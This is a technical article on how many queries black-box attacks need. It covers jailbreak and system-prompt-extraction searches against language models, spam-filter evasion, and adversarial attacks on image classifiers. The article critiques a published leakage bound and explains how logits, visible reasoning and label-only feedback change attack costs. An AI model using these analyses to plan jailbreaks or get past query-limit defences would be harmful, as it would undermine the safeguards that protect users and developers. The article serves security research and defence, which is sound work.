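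Vempala shows that the search is hard even with a stronger oracle, which after every "no" also identifies a wall of the box that the queried point lies beyond. Each query then has at most 2*n* + 1 possible replies, and each full sequence of replies narrows the possible boxes down to one group. Most of the groups that determine the long axis accurately have a probability of at most e^(−*an*²/log *n*), for some constant *a*, so a successful search must be able to end in at least about e^(*an*²/log *n*) different groups. Since *T* queries can produce at most (2*n* + 1)^*T* sequences of replies, *T* must be at least of order *n*²/log² *n*.

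Even with exact function values instead of one-bit replies, a search can need a nearly quadratic number of queries if the function has kinks. *Closing the Oracle-Complexity Gap in Derivative-Free Convex Optimization* (Kerger, 2026) proves that with *d* variables and an accuracy of order 1/√*d*, any deterministic method needs at least order *d*²/log *d* values. The AI model GPT 5.6 Sol Pro found the proof, and Kerger verified it in the Lean programming language.

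Kerger's searcher knows the ball to search but not the function, while Vempala's knows the function but not the set. Van Apeldoorn, Gilyén and colleagues (2018), in *Convex optimization using quantum oracles*, explain how to rewrite either kind of problem as the other. So on the hardest convex problems, a searcher that starts from a success needs at most logarithmic factors more queries with yes-or-no answers than with exact values. Kerger's result does not settle whether randomized methods could use exact values more efficiently.

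### Starting without one

Without a known starting ball, no polynomial number of membership queries is enough. Van Apeldoorn and colleagues show why with a small box hidden at one of 2^*n* positions. In each of the *n* coordinates, the box covers either the range from −½ to 0 or from ½ to 1. The searcher has to find the box to find the point with the largest sum of coordinates. The positions do not overlap, so each query tests at most one of them, and almost every reply is "no".

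This is a needle-in-a-haystack function. As Doerr explains, the best way to find a needle hidden among *N* places is to try them in random order without repeats, which takes (*N* + 1)/2 queries on average. Each extra coordinate doubles the number of places. The search takes about 524,000 queries for *n* = 20, where there are 1,048,576 places, and about 6 × 10²⁹ for *n* = 100.

The box is easy to find if the searcher can ask which of two points is closer to it. The searcher compares two points that differ in only one coordinate, which is −¼ in one point and ¾ in the other. The closer point has that coordinate in the right range. One comparison per coordinate finds the box, so 20 comparisons replace about 524,000 yes-or-no queries. From any point outside the box, some direction reduces the distance to it, but a yes-or-no interface doesn't reveal which.

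In some problems, lacking a starting point adds very few queries. *Query Strategies for Evading Convex-Inducing Classifiers* (Nelson, Rubinstein and colleagues, 2010) studies a spammer who wants to change a message as little as possible to get it past a filter. The message has *D* numerical features, and the size of a change is the weighted sum of the changes to all the features. The spammer sees only whether the filter blocks each message. If the blocked messages form a convex set, the spammer can find a message that gets through with nearly the smallest possible change, using a number of queries roughly proportional to *D*.

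All changes up to a given cost form a diamond around the original message, with 2*D* corners that each change only one feature. If the filter blocks every corner, convexity guarantees that it blocks the whole diamond, so any acceptable message must cost more. If one corner gets through, the spammer has an acceptable message and can try a smaller diamond. With 100 features, and a lowest acceptable cost up to a million times the smallest cost tried, the spammer finds a first acceptable message within 1,000 queries. Getting to within 10% of the lowest cost takes at most another 1,400.

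Small changes to the problem can make it far harder. If the spammer measures cost by straight-line distance, the diamond becomes a ball with no corners to test, and Nelson and colleagues show that the number of queries can grow exponentially with *D*. If the accepted messages form the convex set, their method for the original cost takes about *D*⁵ queries. A later method by Lee and colleagues reduces that to Õ(*D*²), given a known starting ball.

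The spammer does not need to start with a successful message because every direction out of the blocked set leads to one. A jailbreak must also fulfil the harmful request, so a prompt that moves far from that request and gets a harmless answer does not count. Successful prompts may therefore resemble the hidden box more than the open space around a convex set.

### The price of random refusals

A membership oracle gives the same reply each time it gets the same query, apart from small errors near a boundary. But a model that samples its replies will usually refuse a prompt whose success probability *p* is small, even though the prompt can work.

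If tries are independent, the chance of at least one success in *N* tries is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*. Reaching a 95% chance therefore takes ln 0.05 / ln(1 − *p*) tries, or roughly 3/*p*. For prompt A from the earlier example, with *p* = 0.0001, this is about 30,000 tries. By the same calculation, a searcher who gets 30,000 refusals in a row can conclude with 95% confidence only that *p* is below about 0.0001.

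Finding out whether prompt B, with *p* = 0.00015, is better than A takes far longer. Suppose the searcher accepts a 5% risk of calling B better when the two are equal and a 5% risk of missing an improvement of this size. With the usual bell-curve approximation, the number of tries for each prompt is

*N* = (1.645 + 1.645)² × [*p*_A(1 − *p*_A) + *p*_B(1 − *p*_B)] / (*p*_B − *p*_A)²,

where 1.645 is the number of standard deviations that leaves 5% in one tail. For A and B this gives about 1.1 million tries each. A would succeed about 108 times and B about 162 times, and random variation in the difference between these counts has a standard deviation of about 16.

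| Success probabilities of A and B | Tries for a 95% chance of one success with A | Tries per prompt to tell B from A | Queries per prompt with an exact log-probability of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 and 0.00015 | about 30,000 | about 1,100,000 | 1 |
| 0.001 and 0.0015 | about 3,000 | about 108,000 | 1 |
| 0.01 and 0.015 | 299 | about 10,700 | 1 |
| 0.10 and 0.15 | 29 | about 940 | 1 |
| 0.40 and 0.60 | 6 | about 130 | 1 |

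B is 50% more likely to succeed than A in every row, but the comparison takes more than 8,000 times as many tries in the top row as in the bottom one. When *p* is small, the comparison takes about 108/*p* tries for each prompt, so A alone would have succeeded about 100 times before it was finished.

An attacker would need 23 successive 50% improvements to raise a prompt's success rate *p* from 0.0001 to nearly 1. Even if every change the attacker tried were an improvement, testing both prompts afresh at each step would take about 6.5 million tries, a third of them on the first step. Smaller improvements take even more tries to confirm, about 23 million per prompt for a 10% improvement at *p* = 0.0001.

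If an interface returned the exact log-probability of success, one query per prompt would distinguish any of these pairs. No ordinary interface returns that number, which would have to account for every possible successful reply. The probability of a particular first token can stand in for it, as in the earlier example, only if that token reliably marks a success. *Minimal, Local, Causal Explanations for Jailbreak Success in Large Language Models* (2026) measures refusal by the first token and reports cases where this fails because a refusal and a successful jailbreak begin with the same token. A first-token probability is therefore only a proxy for *p*, and improving it may leave *p* unchanged.

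### What the attacker does not know

*Query Complexity of Adversarial Attacks* (Głuch and Urbanke, 2020) proves a lower bound on the number of queries needed to attack a two-class classifier. The bound holds even if the attacker has unlimited computing power and knows the task, the distribution of inputs and the training algorithm. The attacker doesn't know the training examples or any random choices made during training. An attacker who also knew these could reproduce the classifier and would need no queries.

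The attacker may move each input by at most a fixed small distance. An attacker with full access to the classifier could cause errors on some share η of inputs this way. The black-box attacker asks *q* yes-or-no questions, each about how the classifier labels one point, and then must commit to a rule for moving every input. The attack succeeds if the rule causes errors on at least η/2 of inputs. Głuch and Urbanke define the query complexity as the smallest *q* that lets some attacker succeed with probability at least 0.99 over the random draw of training examples.

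Let β be the highest probability with which any single rule succeeds when the attacker chooses it without asking anything. The theorem gives

*q* ≥ log₂(0.99/β).

The proof treats the attacker's strategy as a tree that splits in two at each yes-or-no reply, so after *q* replies the attacker can end up with at most 2^*q* different rules. Each rule works with probability at most β over the classifiers that training might have produced, so the probability that at least one of them works is at most 2^*q* × β. The attacker needs this probability to be at least 0.99, which gives the lower bound on *q*.

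Higher accuracy raises the bound, because an attacker guessing blindly is less likely to find an error. If every point within the attacker's reach has at most a probability δ of being misclassified, a version of the theorem requires at least log₂(η/(3δ)) queries. Głuch and Urbanke discuss a network that earlier researchers trained to separate two concentric spheres in 500 dimensions. Its estimated error rate was 10⁻²⁰, yet small changes caused errors on about half of inputs. Using that error rate as δ would give a bound of 64 queries. Głuch and Urbanke expect that an attack on such a network is possible with on the order of *d*² queries (250,000 for *d* = 500, ignoring constants), because about that many numbers describe its whole boundary.

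The bound can also be large for simple classifiers if the attacker is uncertain about many separate details. In another example from Głuch and Urbanke, the inputs lie on two parallel line segments, each of length *m*, and the segment determines the class. A nearest-neighbour classifier stores about 2*m* random training examples and gives each new input the class of the closest one. If the examples leave a long gap on one segment, an input in that gap may be closest to an example on the other segment, and the classifier then gives it the wrong class.

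An attacker who can move inputs by a tenth of the distance between the segments can exploit these gaps but has to know where they are. Finding a gap in one place doesn't help the attacker find gaps further along. Głuch and Urbanke prove that the attacker needs at least Θ(*m*) queries, so doubling the training set doubles the guaranteed minimum. This result uses a stricter definition of success, which requires the attacker, with probability at least 0.9, to achieve a fraction 1 − λ of the errors possible with full access, where λ is between 0 and 1 and depends on the distance between the segments.

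This bound grows in proportion to *m* because it comes from the logarithm of the probability that a blind guess is right about enough of the gaps, and that probability falls exponentially as *m* grows.

If the developer instead trains a classifier that separates the segments with a single straight line, the attacker can find two points on that line by repeated halving, and those two points determine the line. The number of queries then doesn't depend on *m*. The data are the same in both cases, so the difference comes only from the training algorithm.

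A defender can also add uncertainty on purpose. Głuch and Urbanke describe a randomized defence that works on top of any classifier, but its guarantee is weak for inputs with many dimensions. With 10,000 dimensions, and ignoring constants, it guarantees protection against 100 queries only if the attacker's changes are 10,000 times smaller than the distance between the classes.

### Between twenty queries and a million

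The counting argument also applies to a simplified jailbreak search in which each prompt either always works or never does. The unknown classifier becomes the unknown set of prompts that work, and β becomes the probability that the attacker's best first guess works.

Suppose β is 2⁻²⁰, or about one in a million. The logarithmic lower bound is then about 20 queries. An attacker who makes independent guesses, each with this probability of success, needs about a million on average and about 3.1 million for a 95% chance of success. In general, the lower bound grows as log(1/*p*) and the number of blind guesses needed grows as 1/*p*, where *p* is the success probability of one guess.

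Succeeding in 20 queries would require every reply to rule out half of the remaining possibilities. The attacker would need prompts that about half of all plausible models would refuse, and each reply would have to reveal something about the final attack. If each candidate attack instead has an independent one-in-a-million chance of working, a refusal rules out that candidate but gives no information about the rest.

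Most problems probably lie between these extremes. Suppose an attack works only if the attacker makes several independent choices correctly, and the probability of guessing all of them at once is 2⁻²⁰.

| What a reply reveals | Average number of queries with random guesses |
|---|---|
| Only whether every choice is right | 1,048,576 |
| Each of two choices separately, at 1 in 1,024 each | 2,048 |
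| Each of four choices separately, at 1 in 32 each | 128 |
| Each of twenty choices separately, at 1 in 2 each | 40, or at most 20 without repeating a wrong guess |

The logarithmic bound is the same for every row, because it depends only on the probability of a correct blind guess. A defender who knows only this probability can therefore guarantee no more than about 20 queries, even if the real attack would take a million. To guarantee more, the defender has to show that replies to failed prompts don't help the attacker solve the problem one part at a time.

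## A proposed bound based on bits leaked per query

If failed attempts reveal more, a search should take fewer queries. Kaneko and Baldwin (2025), in *Bits Leaked per Query*, turned this idea into a formula. They claim that an attacker needs at least log₂(1/ε)/*I* queries, where *I* is the number of bits of information that each reply leaks and ε is the probability of failure that the attacker will accept. (In optimization theory, ε is a distance from the lowest value instead.)

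The proof of the formula contains an error, and the formula fails in some simple cases. A weaker bound does hold, and the paper's experiments don't depend on the proof. NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, accepted the paper as a Spotlight. *How many queries does it take to break an AI?* (2025), an article from Kaneko and Baldwin's university, MBZUAI, suggests that developers measure *I* for an interface and use the formula to work out how many queries to allow.

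### Entropy and mutual information

Entropy measures how uncertain someone is about an unknown quantity *T*. If *T* takes the value *t* with probability P(*t*), its entropy in bits is

H(*T*) = Σ P(*t*) log₂(1/P(*t*)),

where the sum runs over all possible values. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, and a choice among 1,024 equally likely passwords has 10. A yes-or-no question with a nearly certain answer has very little. Prompt A from the earlier example succeeds with probability 0.0001, so the entropy of its next result is about 0.0015 bits. The usual symbol for the entropy of a yes-or-no question is h(*p*), where *p* is the probability of a yes.

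Mutual information measures how much a signal *Z* reduces this uncertainty on average:

I(*Z*;*T*) = H(*T*) − H(*T*|*Z*),

where H(*T*|*Z*) is the average uncertainty about *T* that remains after seeing *Z*. If *T* is a fair coin and *Z* always matches it, nothing remains, and the mutual information is 1 bit. If *Z* matches it 75% of the time, 0.811 bits remain, so *Z* carries 0.189. Mutual information can never exceed H(*T*), because nobody can learn more about *T* than there is to know.

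In Kaneko and Baldwin's framework, *Z* is everything the attacker sees in response to one query. It always includes the text of the answer, and may also include logits or the reasoning that some models write out before they answer. *T* is what the attacker wants to learn, such as a developer's hidden instructions to the model (the system prompt) or a text that the model was trained to forget. For a jailbreak, *T* is a flag that records success or failure.

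### Where the proof goes wrong

The theorem covers attackers who choose each query after seeing the earlier replies. *I* is the most information about *T* that the reply to any one prompt reveals, and the theorem assumes *T* stays fixed throughout the attack.

The proof starts from Fano's inequality, a standard result about how accurately anyone can guess *T* from limited evidence. For a yes-or-no *T*, an error probability of at most ε (with ε no more than ½) is possible only if the evidence leaves at most h(ε) bits of uncertainty. If *N* replies supply at most *N* × *I* bits, it follows that

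*N* ≥ (H(*T*) − h(ε))/*I*.

Kaneko and Baldwin correctly note that h(ε) is smaller than log₂(1/ε). Replacing h(ε) with log₂(1/ε) weakens the result to *N* × *I* ≥ H(*T*) − log₂(1/ε). They instead write *N* × *I* ≥ log₂(1/ε), which drops H(*T*) and changes the minus sign to a plus.

If the reply reveals how a fair coin landed, *I* is 1 bit, and one query leaves no chance of error. Yet the published formula requires 10 queries for ε = 1/1024 and 20 for one in a million. Fano's inequality gives a minimum of 0.989 for ε = 1/1024, which rounds up to one query. The formula also fails with a little noise. If the reply is wrong one time in 2,048, one query still meets the 1/1024 target, but the formula requires 11.

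The proof also assumes that no later query can reveal more than the best first query. Suppose *T* consists of a 10-bit password and a 1,000-bit file. The service gives the password to anyone who asks but shows the file only to someone who enters the password. The best first query is to ask for the password, which reveals 10 bits. Guessing the password reveals less on average, because a guess opens the file only once in 1,024 tries. By the proof's reasoning, two queries could reveal at most 20 bits, but asking for the password and then entering it reveals all 1,010.

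Tsai, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Daydreaming*, prove a version that avoids both errors. They study how a customer could reconstruct the hidden instructions and files behind an AI service. For *K* equally likely possibilities, their bound is equivalent to

*N* ≥ ((1 − ε) log₂ *K* − 1)/*C*,

where *C* is the most that one reply could reveal at any point in the search, whatever the attacker believes by then.

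Kaneko and Baldwin derive almost the same formula for targets with *K* possible values, then replace the numerator with log₂(1/ε). That step is valid only if *K* is large enough that the original numerator is at least log₂(1/ε). For a system prompt with 1,000 bits of entropy and a 1% error rate, the original numerator is 989 and log₂(1/ε) is 6.6, so the simplified bound is true but less than 1% of the original. For a yes-or-no flag such as jailbreak success, *K* is 2 and the original numerator is negative, so the formula gives no useful bound.

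They also extend the theorem to a *T* that can take any value in a range, which the attacker must estimate to a fixed precision. The right-hand side of their inequality for this case approaches a constant as ε shrinks. They say that log₂(1/ε) dominates, but the inequality contains no such term. The term does appear if the attacker also wants a more precise estimate as ε shrinks, as they assume in an appendix.

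Kaneko and Baldwin moved an assumption about independence in the conference version but left the theorem and its proof unchanged. As of December 2026, there appears to be no correction or published reply. Tsai and colleagues cite the paper only for the general point that leakage depends on what a response exposes.

### When more certainty takes more queries

A log(1/ε) term does arise when every query gives a noisy answer to the same fixed question. *The Sample Complexity of Simple Binary Hypothesis Testing* (Pensia, Jog and Loh, 2024) studies a hidden bit that decides which of two sources produces the data. If the bit is equally likely to be 0 or 1 and the two sources produce similar data, the number of samples needed grows in proportion to log(1/ε).

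Suppose a fair coin is flipped once and each reply independently matches the result 75% of the time. All *N* replies are wrong with probability 1/4^*N*, so some doubt always remains, and reducing it takes more queries. The published formula still gives too high a value.

| Reply to each query | *I* | Minimum from Fano's inequality | Minimum claimed | Queries that are enough for ε = 1/1024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
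| Always matches the coin | 1 bit | 1 | 10 | 1 |
| Matches it 75% of the time | 0.189 bits | 6 | 53 | 33 by majority vote, or 14 on average with early stopping |

With early stopping, the searcher quits as soon as one answer leads the other by seven, and picks the wrong side once in 2,188 times. This is a sequential probability ratio test, the kind of procedure Kaneko and Baldwin use to argue that an attacker can match their bound. In this example it takes almost four times fewer queries than the supposed minimum. They treat mutual information as equal to another measure, the average evidence that a reply gives for the true value over the false one. In the 75% example, that measure is 0.79 bits and the mutual information is 0.19 bits.

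The formula correctly gives a sufficient number of queries. *Sample complexity bounds for the Jensen-Shannon divergence* (Richter, Ben-Ari and colleagues, 2026) proves that log₂(1/ε) divided by this divergence is enough independent samples to tell two sources apart. When *T* is a fair coin, the divergence equals the mutual information. Because the formula gives a sufficient number rather than a minimum, an attacker may need far fewer queries, and a defender who treats it as a safe limit would allow too many.

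Naghshvar and Javidi (2012), in *Active sequential hypothesis testing*, treat the more general case of a searcher who chooses queries to identify one of *K* possibilities. Their lower bound on the number of queries grows with both *K* and the certainty required. Roughly, the searcher needs at least log₂ *K* divided by the most information a reply can carry, plus log(1/ε) divided by the strongest evidence a reply can give against a wrong answer. If a single reply can be conclusive, that evidence is unlimited and the second term disappears, as it does for the coin.

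### Inferring a fact and finding a prompt

Applying the theorem to jailbreaks raises another difficulty. In the theorem, *T* exists before the first query and helps determine every reply, but in the definitions, the attacker computes *T* from the reply by checking whether the attack succeeded. Each try therefore has its own *T*, and the attacker knows its value as soon as the reply arrives.

If the text determines *T*, then I(*Z*;*T*) equals H(*T*), and no additional signal can raise it. For prompt A, each reply carries roughly 0.0015 bits of information about its own success, with or without logits. Logits may help the attacker choose the next prompt, but this definition of *I* doesn't measure that.

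The formula also fails if *T* is a fresh flag for each try and ε is the chance that every try fails. It is exact for a prompt that succeeds half the time. For example, it gives 10 queries for ε = 1/1024, which is the probability of ten failures in a row. But a prompt that works 90% of the time has the same entropy as one that works 10% of the time, so the formula gives 22 queries for both at the same ε. The first prompt actually needs 4 tries, and the second needs 66.

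The underlying problem is that learning a fact differs from finding a prompt that works. An attacker can be certain, and right, that a prompt will fail and still have no jailbreak, or can succeed by luck on the first try without having inferred anything beforehand. *Breach By A Thousand Leaks* (2024) distinguishes attackers who infer forbidden information from those who force a particular output. For hidden secrets, *Multi-Stage Prompt Inference Attacks on Enterprise LLM Systems* (2025) uses a more suitable bound. The minimum number of queries is H(*S*), the entropy of the secret *S*, divided by the bits leaked per query. If the model reveals the secret when asked, one query is enough.

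Kaneko and Baldwin's approach makes most sense for jailbreaks if *T* is the identity of the prompt that works. In a needle-in-a-haystack search with 2²⁰ (1,048,576) candidates, the first try reveals only about 0.00002 bits about which candidate works, and later tries reveal no more than that on average. For a 99% chance of identifying the right candidate, the corrected lower bound is about 919,000 queries, which is close to the 1.04 million needed when trying candidates in random order.

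If each query's signal halved the remaining candidates, *I* would be 1 bit and the bound would fall to 19 queries. Under this definition, logits can reveal something that a refusal does not, and the minimum does vary inversely with *I*. The log(1/ε) term is still wrong. For a one-in-a-billion chance of failure with refusals alone, the published formula gives about 1.46 million queries, more than the number of candidates.

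Real searches are usually easier than this, because many prompts may work and the attacker needs only one. To guarantee a minimum number of queries, a defender would also need an upper limit on how much any reply, at any stage of the search, could reveal about the working prompts. Tsai and colleagues have not proven such a limit, so they decline to claim that their bound constrains attacks at the query budgets they tested.

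### What the experiments measured

Kaneko and Baldwin tested seven models: GPT-4o mini (which they label GPT-4), DeepSeek-R1, three sizes of OLMo 2 and two versions of Llama 4. They tried to jailbreak models, extract system prompts and recover encyclopedia-like articles that they had made models forget. The attacker saw the answer text alone, the text with logits, the text with reasoning, or all three.

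The experiments compared two adaptive attacks, which learn from earlier replies, with a non-adaptive attack that kept paraphrasing the request without using the replies. In one adaptive attack, called PAIR, a second model rewrites the request after each refusal. The other, a version of GCG (greedy coordinate gradient), changes a string of tokens attached to the request. Each attack stopped after 2,000 queries. A jailbreak counted as successful if OpenAI's moderation tool flagged the reply as harmful, which is a looser test than whether the reply fulfilled the request.

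The reported number of queries fell from about a thousand with text alone to about a hundred with logits and a few dozen with full visible reasoning. Kaneko and Baldwin also plotted the number of queries against their estimates of *I*, both on logarithmic scales. For adaptive attacks, the average slopes for the seven models ranged from −0.97 to −1.03. A slope of −1 means that doubling *I* halves the number of queries. For non-adaptive attacks, the slopes ranged from −0.32 to 0.26.

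A slope near −1 fits the published and corrected theorems equally well, because both give a minimum number of queries proportional to 1/*I*. Testing the log(1/ε) term would require varying ε and measuring how the number of queries changes, and Kaneko and Baldwin report no such test. A lower bound also doesn't explain why practical attacks should follow it so closely. If an attack uses its evidence crudely, the number of queries it needs could rise much further above the bound as *I* shrinks. Richter and colleagues show that if a searcher reduces each observation to a single vote and takes the majority, the number of observations they can prove sufficient grows as 1/*I*² for a fair coin *T*.

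The flat slopes of the non-adaptive attacks result mostly from the design. An attack that ignores logits takes the same number of queries whether or not they are visible, so raising the estimate of *I* only moves the point horizontally on the plot.

The estimates of *I* are harder to interpret than the query counts. Kaneko and Baldwin trained a small neural network, built on the language model RoBERTa, to tell which signals went with success and which with failure. They computed three estimates from it and took the highest, a choice they call conservative. In theory, each estimate is a lower bound on the true mutual information. But *I* is in the denominator, so underestimating it makes the supposed minimum number of queries too high. A defender who wants a safe minimum needs an upper bound on *I*.

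They report that revealing logits or reasoning adds about half a bit per query. If the text already determines the success flag, the true increase is zero for any given set of replies. The estimates may have risen because the network could predict success more easily from the richer signals. They may also reflect how often the attacks succeeded. As the success rate per query rises from 0.1% to 10%, the entropy of the flag rises from 0.011 to 0.47 bits and the average number of tries falls from 1,000 to 10. Better attacks would then produce an inverse relation between queries and *I*, with a slope of about −1.2 on a logarithmic plot, even if *I* played no part in making them better.

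Kaneko and Baldwin's text also doesn't match their table in two places. They write that no adaptive slope differs significantly from −1, but the table gives a *p*-value of 0.039 for DeepSeek-R1. One such result among about 20 regressions is unsurprising. They also say they used GPT-4o mini and DeepSeek-R1 only for jailbreaks, but the table averages three kinds of attack for every model.

### A gradient attack without gradients

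The original GCG needs white-box access, which a closed model such as GPT-4o mini doesn't allow. Kaneko and Baldwin's appendix describes a version that uses no gradients. It tests replacement tokens and keeps those that make words of acceptance more likely relative to words of refusal. The attack takes these likelihoods from the logits when they are visible, and otherwise estimates them by sampling replies. The GCG results therefore compare two ways of getting the same score through queries, and don't show what access to gradients would add.

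It is unclear how many queries this attack took. The paper describes it as testing every candidate token at each position. A language model's vocabulary usually contains tens of thousands of tokens or more, so if the candidates were the whole vocabulary and each test counted as a query, a single position would exceed the limit of 2,000 many times over. The paper doesn't explain how these tests were counted. The limit also makes the text-only figure uncertain, since an attack that would have succeeded after 5,000 queries can contribute at most 2,000 to an average.

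One log-probability can replace the many samples needed to estimate a small probability, as the comparison of prompts A and B showed. This plausibly explains the drop from about a thousand queries to a hundred, even without the theorem. The exact factor of ten is much less certain, because it depends on how the attack samples and how Kaneko and Baldwin counted its queries.

Visible reasoning could also help by showing PAIR's rewriting model which part of a request led to the refusal, which can be more useful than a number. But the experiment doesn't isolate this effect. Kaneko and Baldwin got reasoning from GPT-4o mini and the OLMo 2 models by telling them to think step by step, and that instruction can change the answer as well as reveal the reasoning behind it. A cleaner test would keep the model's behaviour the same and only hide or show the reasoning.

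A similar problem affects their tests of sampling randomness. They lowered the temperature from 1.0 to 0.3 and, in separate tests, limited sampling to a smaller set of likely tokens. The estimated leakage fell and attacks took more queries. But a model that usually refuses may also produce fewer accidental successes when its sampling is less random, regardless of what the attacker learns.

Tsai and colleagues provide a more controlled comparison, although their attackers were reconstructing hidden instructions and files rather than looking for jailbreaks. They sent Claude Opus 5 the same set of tasks under each level of access. An attacker who saw only the final results built a copy that succeeded on 40% of new tasks. When the attacker also saw which tools the model had used and what they returned, the copy succeeded on 57%. The success rate was 31% without hidden instructions and 63% with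 the originals. Giving the attacker still more information, including results from the same system without the hidden instructions, did not raise the success rate further.

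## Experiments on image classifiers

Between 2017 and 2020, researchers attacked individual image classifiers several times with the same goal, varying how much of the model's output the attacker could see. Studies of language models rarely make this comparison. The classifiers are old and much simpler than a language model, but the results show how many more queries an attacker needs without scores.

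An image classifier computes a probability for every class it knows, such as "tiger cat" or "dalmatian", and outputs the most probable one as its label. An adversarial example is an image altered slightly to make the classifier mislabel it. An untargeted attack succeeds if it produces any wrong label, while a targeted attack must produce a particular one. Most of these experiments used ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, and limited how much the attacker could change any pixel value. The usual limit was 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1, or about 13 of the 255 brightness steps in an ordinary image file.

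### One model, three kinds of feedback

In *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information* (2018), Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues ran targeted attacks on the Inception-v3 network, changing each colour value by at most 0.05. Each image had 299 × 299 pixels with three colour values per pixel, so the attacker could adjust 268,203 numbers.

| What the attacker saw | Images tested | Success rate | Median queries | Multiple of the first row |
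|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probabilities of all classes | 1,000 | 99.2% | 11,550 | 1 |
| Top label and its probability | 1,000 | 93.6% | 49,624 | 4.3 |
| Top label only | 100 | 90% | about 2.7 million | about 230 |

An attacker who sees all the probabilities can estimate which changes make the target label more likely. Computing a single gradient by finite differences in both directions would take 536,406 queries. Ilyas and colleagues instead queried the classifier with random noise added to the whole image, and again with the same noise subtracted, then compared the two probabilities. Twenty-five such pairs, or 50 queries, gave a rough gradient. The median attack needed about 230 of these rough gradients, which together took 2% of the queries needed for one precise gradient.

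An attacker who sees only the top label's probability learns nothing about the target class from the original photograph, because the target isn't the top label. Ilyas and colleagues therefore started from a photograph of the target class and gradually blended in the original while keeping the target as the top label. The fourfold rise in queries may come partly from this different starting point and partly from the missing scores.

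When the classifier returned only labels, they estimated a score by sampling. They made 50 copies of an image, each with random noise of at most 0.001 per pixel value, and counted how many still got the target label. If 40 copies of one image keep the label and 30 copies of another do, the first image is probably further inside the target's region. This works only near the boundary of that region, where some copies keep the label and others lose it.

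Each score now took 50 queries, and each rough gradient took 2,500. Multiplying the median in the second row by 50 gives 2.5 million, close to the 2.7 million that Ilyas and colleagues measured. Nearly all of the last increase therefore seems to come from their way of replacing scores, so a method that used labels more efficiently could need fewer queries.

Ilyas and colleagues cite a commercial image filter that charged at least $2.40 per 1,000 queries. At that price, the median attack would cost about $28 with full probabilities and about $6,500 with only labels. They also used their partial-score method on Google Cloud Vision, a commercial service that returned scores for only some labels, and got it to label a photograph of skiers as a dog. That attack used a looser limit of 0.1.

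### How label-only attacks became cheaper

*Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks* (Brendel, Rauber and Bethge, 2017) introduced the Boundary Attack, which uses no scores. The attacker starts from an image that already has a wrong label, such as random noise, and gradually makes it look more like the original. In each round, the attacker takes a random sideways step, which keeps the distance to the original the same, and a small step towards the original. The attacker keeps the new image only if its label is still wrong. The attack adjusts the step size so that about half of the sideways steps succeed, the rate at which a yes-or-no reply gives the most information.

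On ResNet-50, another ImageNet network, the Boundary Attack took an average of about 1.2 million queries per image, over 20 images, to reach the point where it could not shrink the change any further. It needed far fewer to reach a change that people would barely notice. In one targeted example, it took about 10,000 queries to turn a picture of a dalmatian into what any person would call a cat, while the classifier still labelled it a dalmatian.

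The Boundary Attack discards steps that fail. *HopSkipJumpAttack* (Chen, Jordan and Wainwright, 2019) uses failed steps as well as successful ones to choose a direction. The attacker first finds the boundary by repeatedly halving the interval between the original image and a mislabelled one. From that point, the attacker tries a batch of tiny random changes, 100 at first, then adds up those that kept the wrong label and subtracts those that lost it. The result points roughly away from the boundary, into the region of wrong labels. The attacker moves that way, returns to the boundary at a point closer to the original, and repeats the process.

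Chen and colleagues compared the two methods on ResNet-50 with 100 images, each 224 × 224 pixels (150,528 numbers). They measured the largest change to any pixel value in each image and report the median over all images.

| Goal and method | 1,000 queries | 5,000 queries | 20,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untargeted, Boundary Attack | 0.262 | 0.234 | 0.030 |
| Untargeted, HopSkipJump | 0.057 | 0.017 | 0.007 |
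| Targeted, Boundary Attack | 0.615 | 0.596 | 0.326 |
| Targeted, HopSkipJump | 0.329 | 0.219 | 0.091 |

The Boundary Attack needed between 5,000 and 20,000 queries on the median image for an untargeted attack within the usual limit of 0.05, and HopSkipJump needed somewhat more than 1,000. For a targeted attack, even HopSkipJump had not reached 0.05 after 20,000 queries.

*Sign-OPT* (2019) reports a similar reduction, with 5 to 10 times fewer queries than the best earlier methods. *RayS* (Chen and Gu, 2020) then lowered the median for the untargeted attack on ResNet-50 to 296 queries. Its attacker moves every pixel value up or down by the same amount and searches for the pattern of ups and downs that reaches a wrong label with the smallest change. The attacker flips the direction of large blocks first and smaller blocks later. After each flip, one query at the smallest successful change so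 far shows whether the new pattern is better. If it is, the attacker uses more queries to find exactly how small a change the new pattern needs.

*RoBIC* (2021) summarizes this history as a fall from about a million queries per image to tens of thousands, then thousands, then fewer than a thousand. This somewhat overstates the progress, because the million queries were for finding the smallest possible change, while the later figures are for finding a change that is small enough. For the fixed goal of an untargeted change within 0.05 on ResNet-50, the number of queries fell from at least 5,000 to about 300.

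### Scores against labels

Methods that use scores also improved. *Square Attack* (Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues, 2019) starts by adding random vertical stripes to the image, then recolours randomly placed squares and keeps each change that brings the classifier closer to a mistake. Its untargeted tests and those of Chen and Gu used the same two networks, limit of 0.05 and cap of 10,000 queries, with 1,000 images for each network.

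| Network | Attack | Feedback | Success rate | Mean queries | Median queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception-v3 | Square Attack | Scores | 99.7% | 197 | 24 |
| Inception-v3 | RayS | Labels | 98.9% | 748 | 370 |
| Inception-v3 | HopSkipJump | Labels | 23.7% | 652 | 362 |
| ResNet-50 | Square Attack | Scores | 100% | 73 | 11 |
| ResNet-50 | RayS | Labels | 99.8% | 574 | 296 |
| ResNet-50 | HopSkipJump | Labels | 19.9% | 750 | 183 |

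Hiding the scores multiplied the median number of queries by 15 on Inception-v3 and by 27 on ResNet-50, but the mean by only 4 and 8, respectively. Hard images dominate the means, so scores probably reduce the number of queries by the largest factor on images that are easy to attack.

These multiples are much lower than the 230 that Ilyas and colleagues found, but theirs was for targeted attacks. For untargeted attacks on ResNet-50, the multiple fell less than the number of label-only queries did, because Andriushchenko and colleagues also reduced the number of score-based queries from a median of 136 for an earlier method called Bandits. Dividing the Boundary Attack's 5,000 or more queries by 136 gives a multiple of at least 37, compared with 27 for the newer pair of attacks.

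The HopSkipJump rows show how leaving out failed runs distorts these figures. On ResNet-50, HopSkipJump has a lower median than RayS only because its median covers just the fifth of images that were easiest to attack. If every failure used the full 10,000 queries, HopSkipJump used about 41,000 queries per success and RayS about 600. These rows may also understate how well HopSkipJump works. In the tests by Chen, Jordan and Wainwright, more than half of the images were within the limit after 5,000 queries, which is hard to reconcile with a 20% success rate after 10,000.

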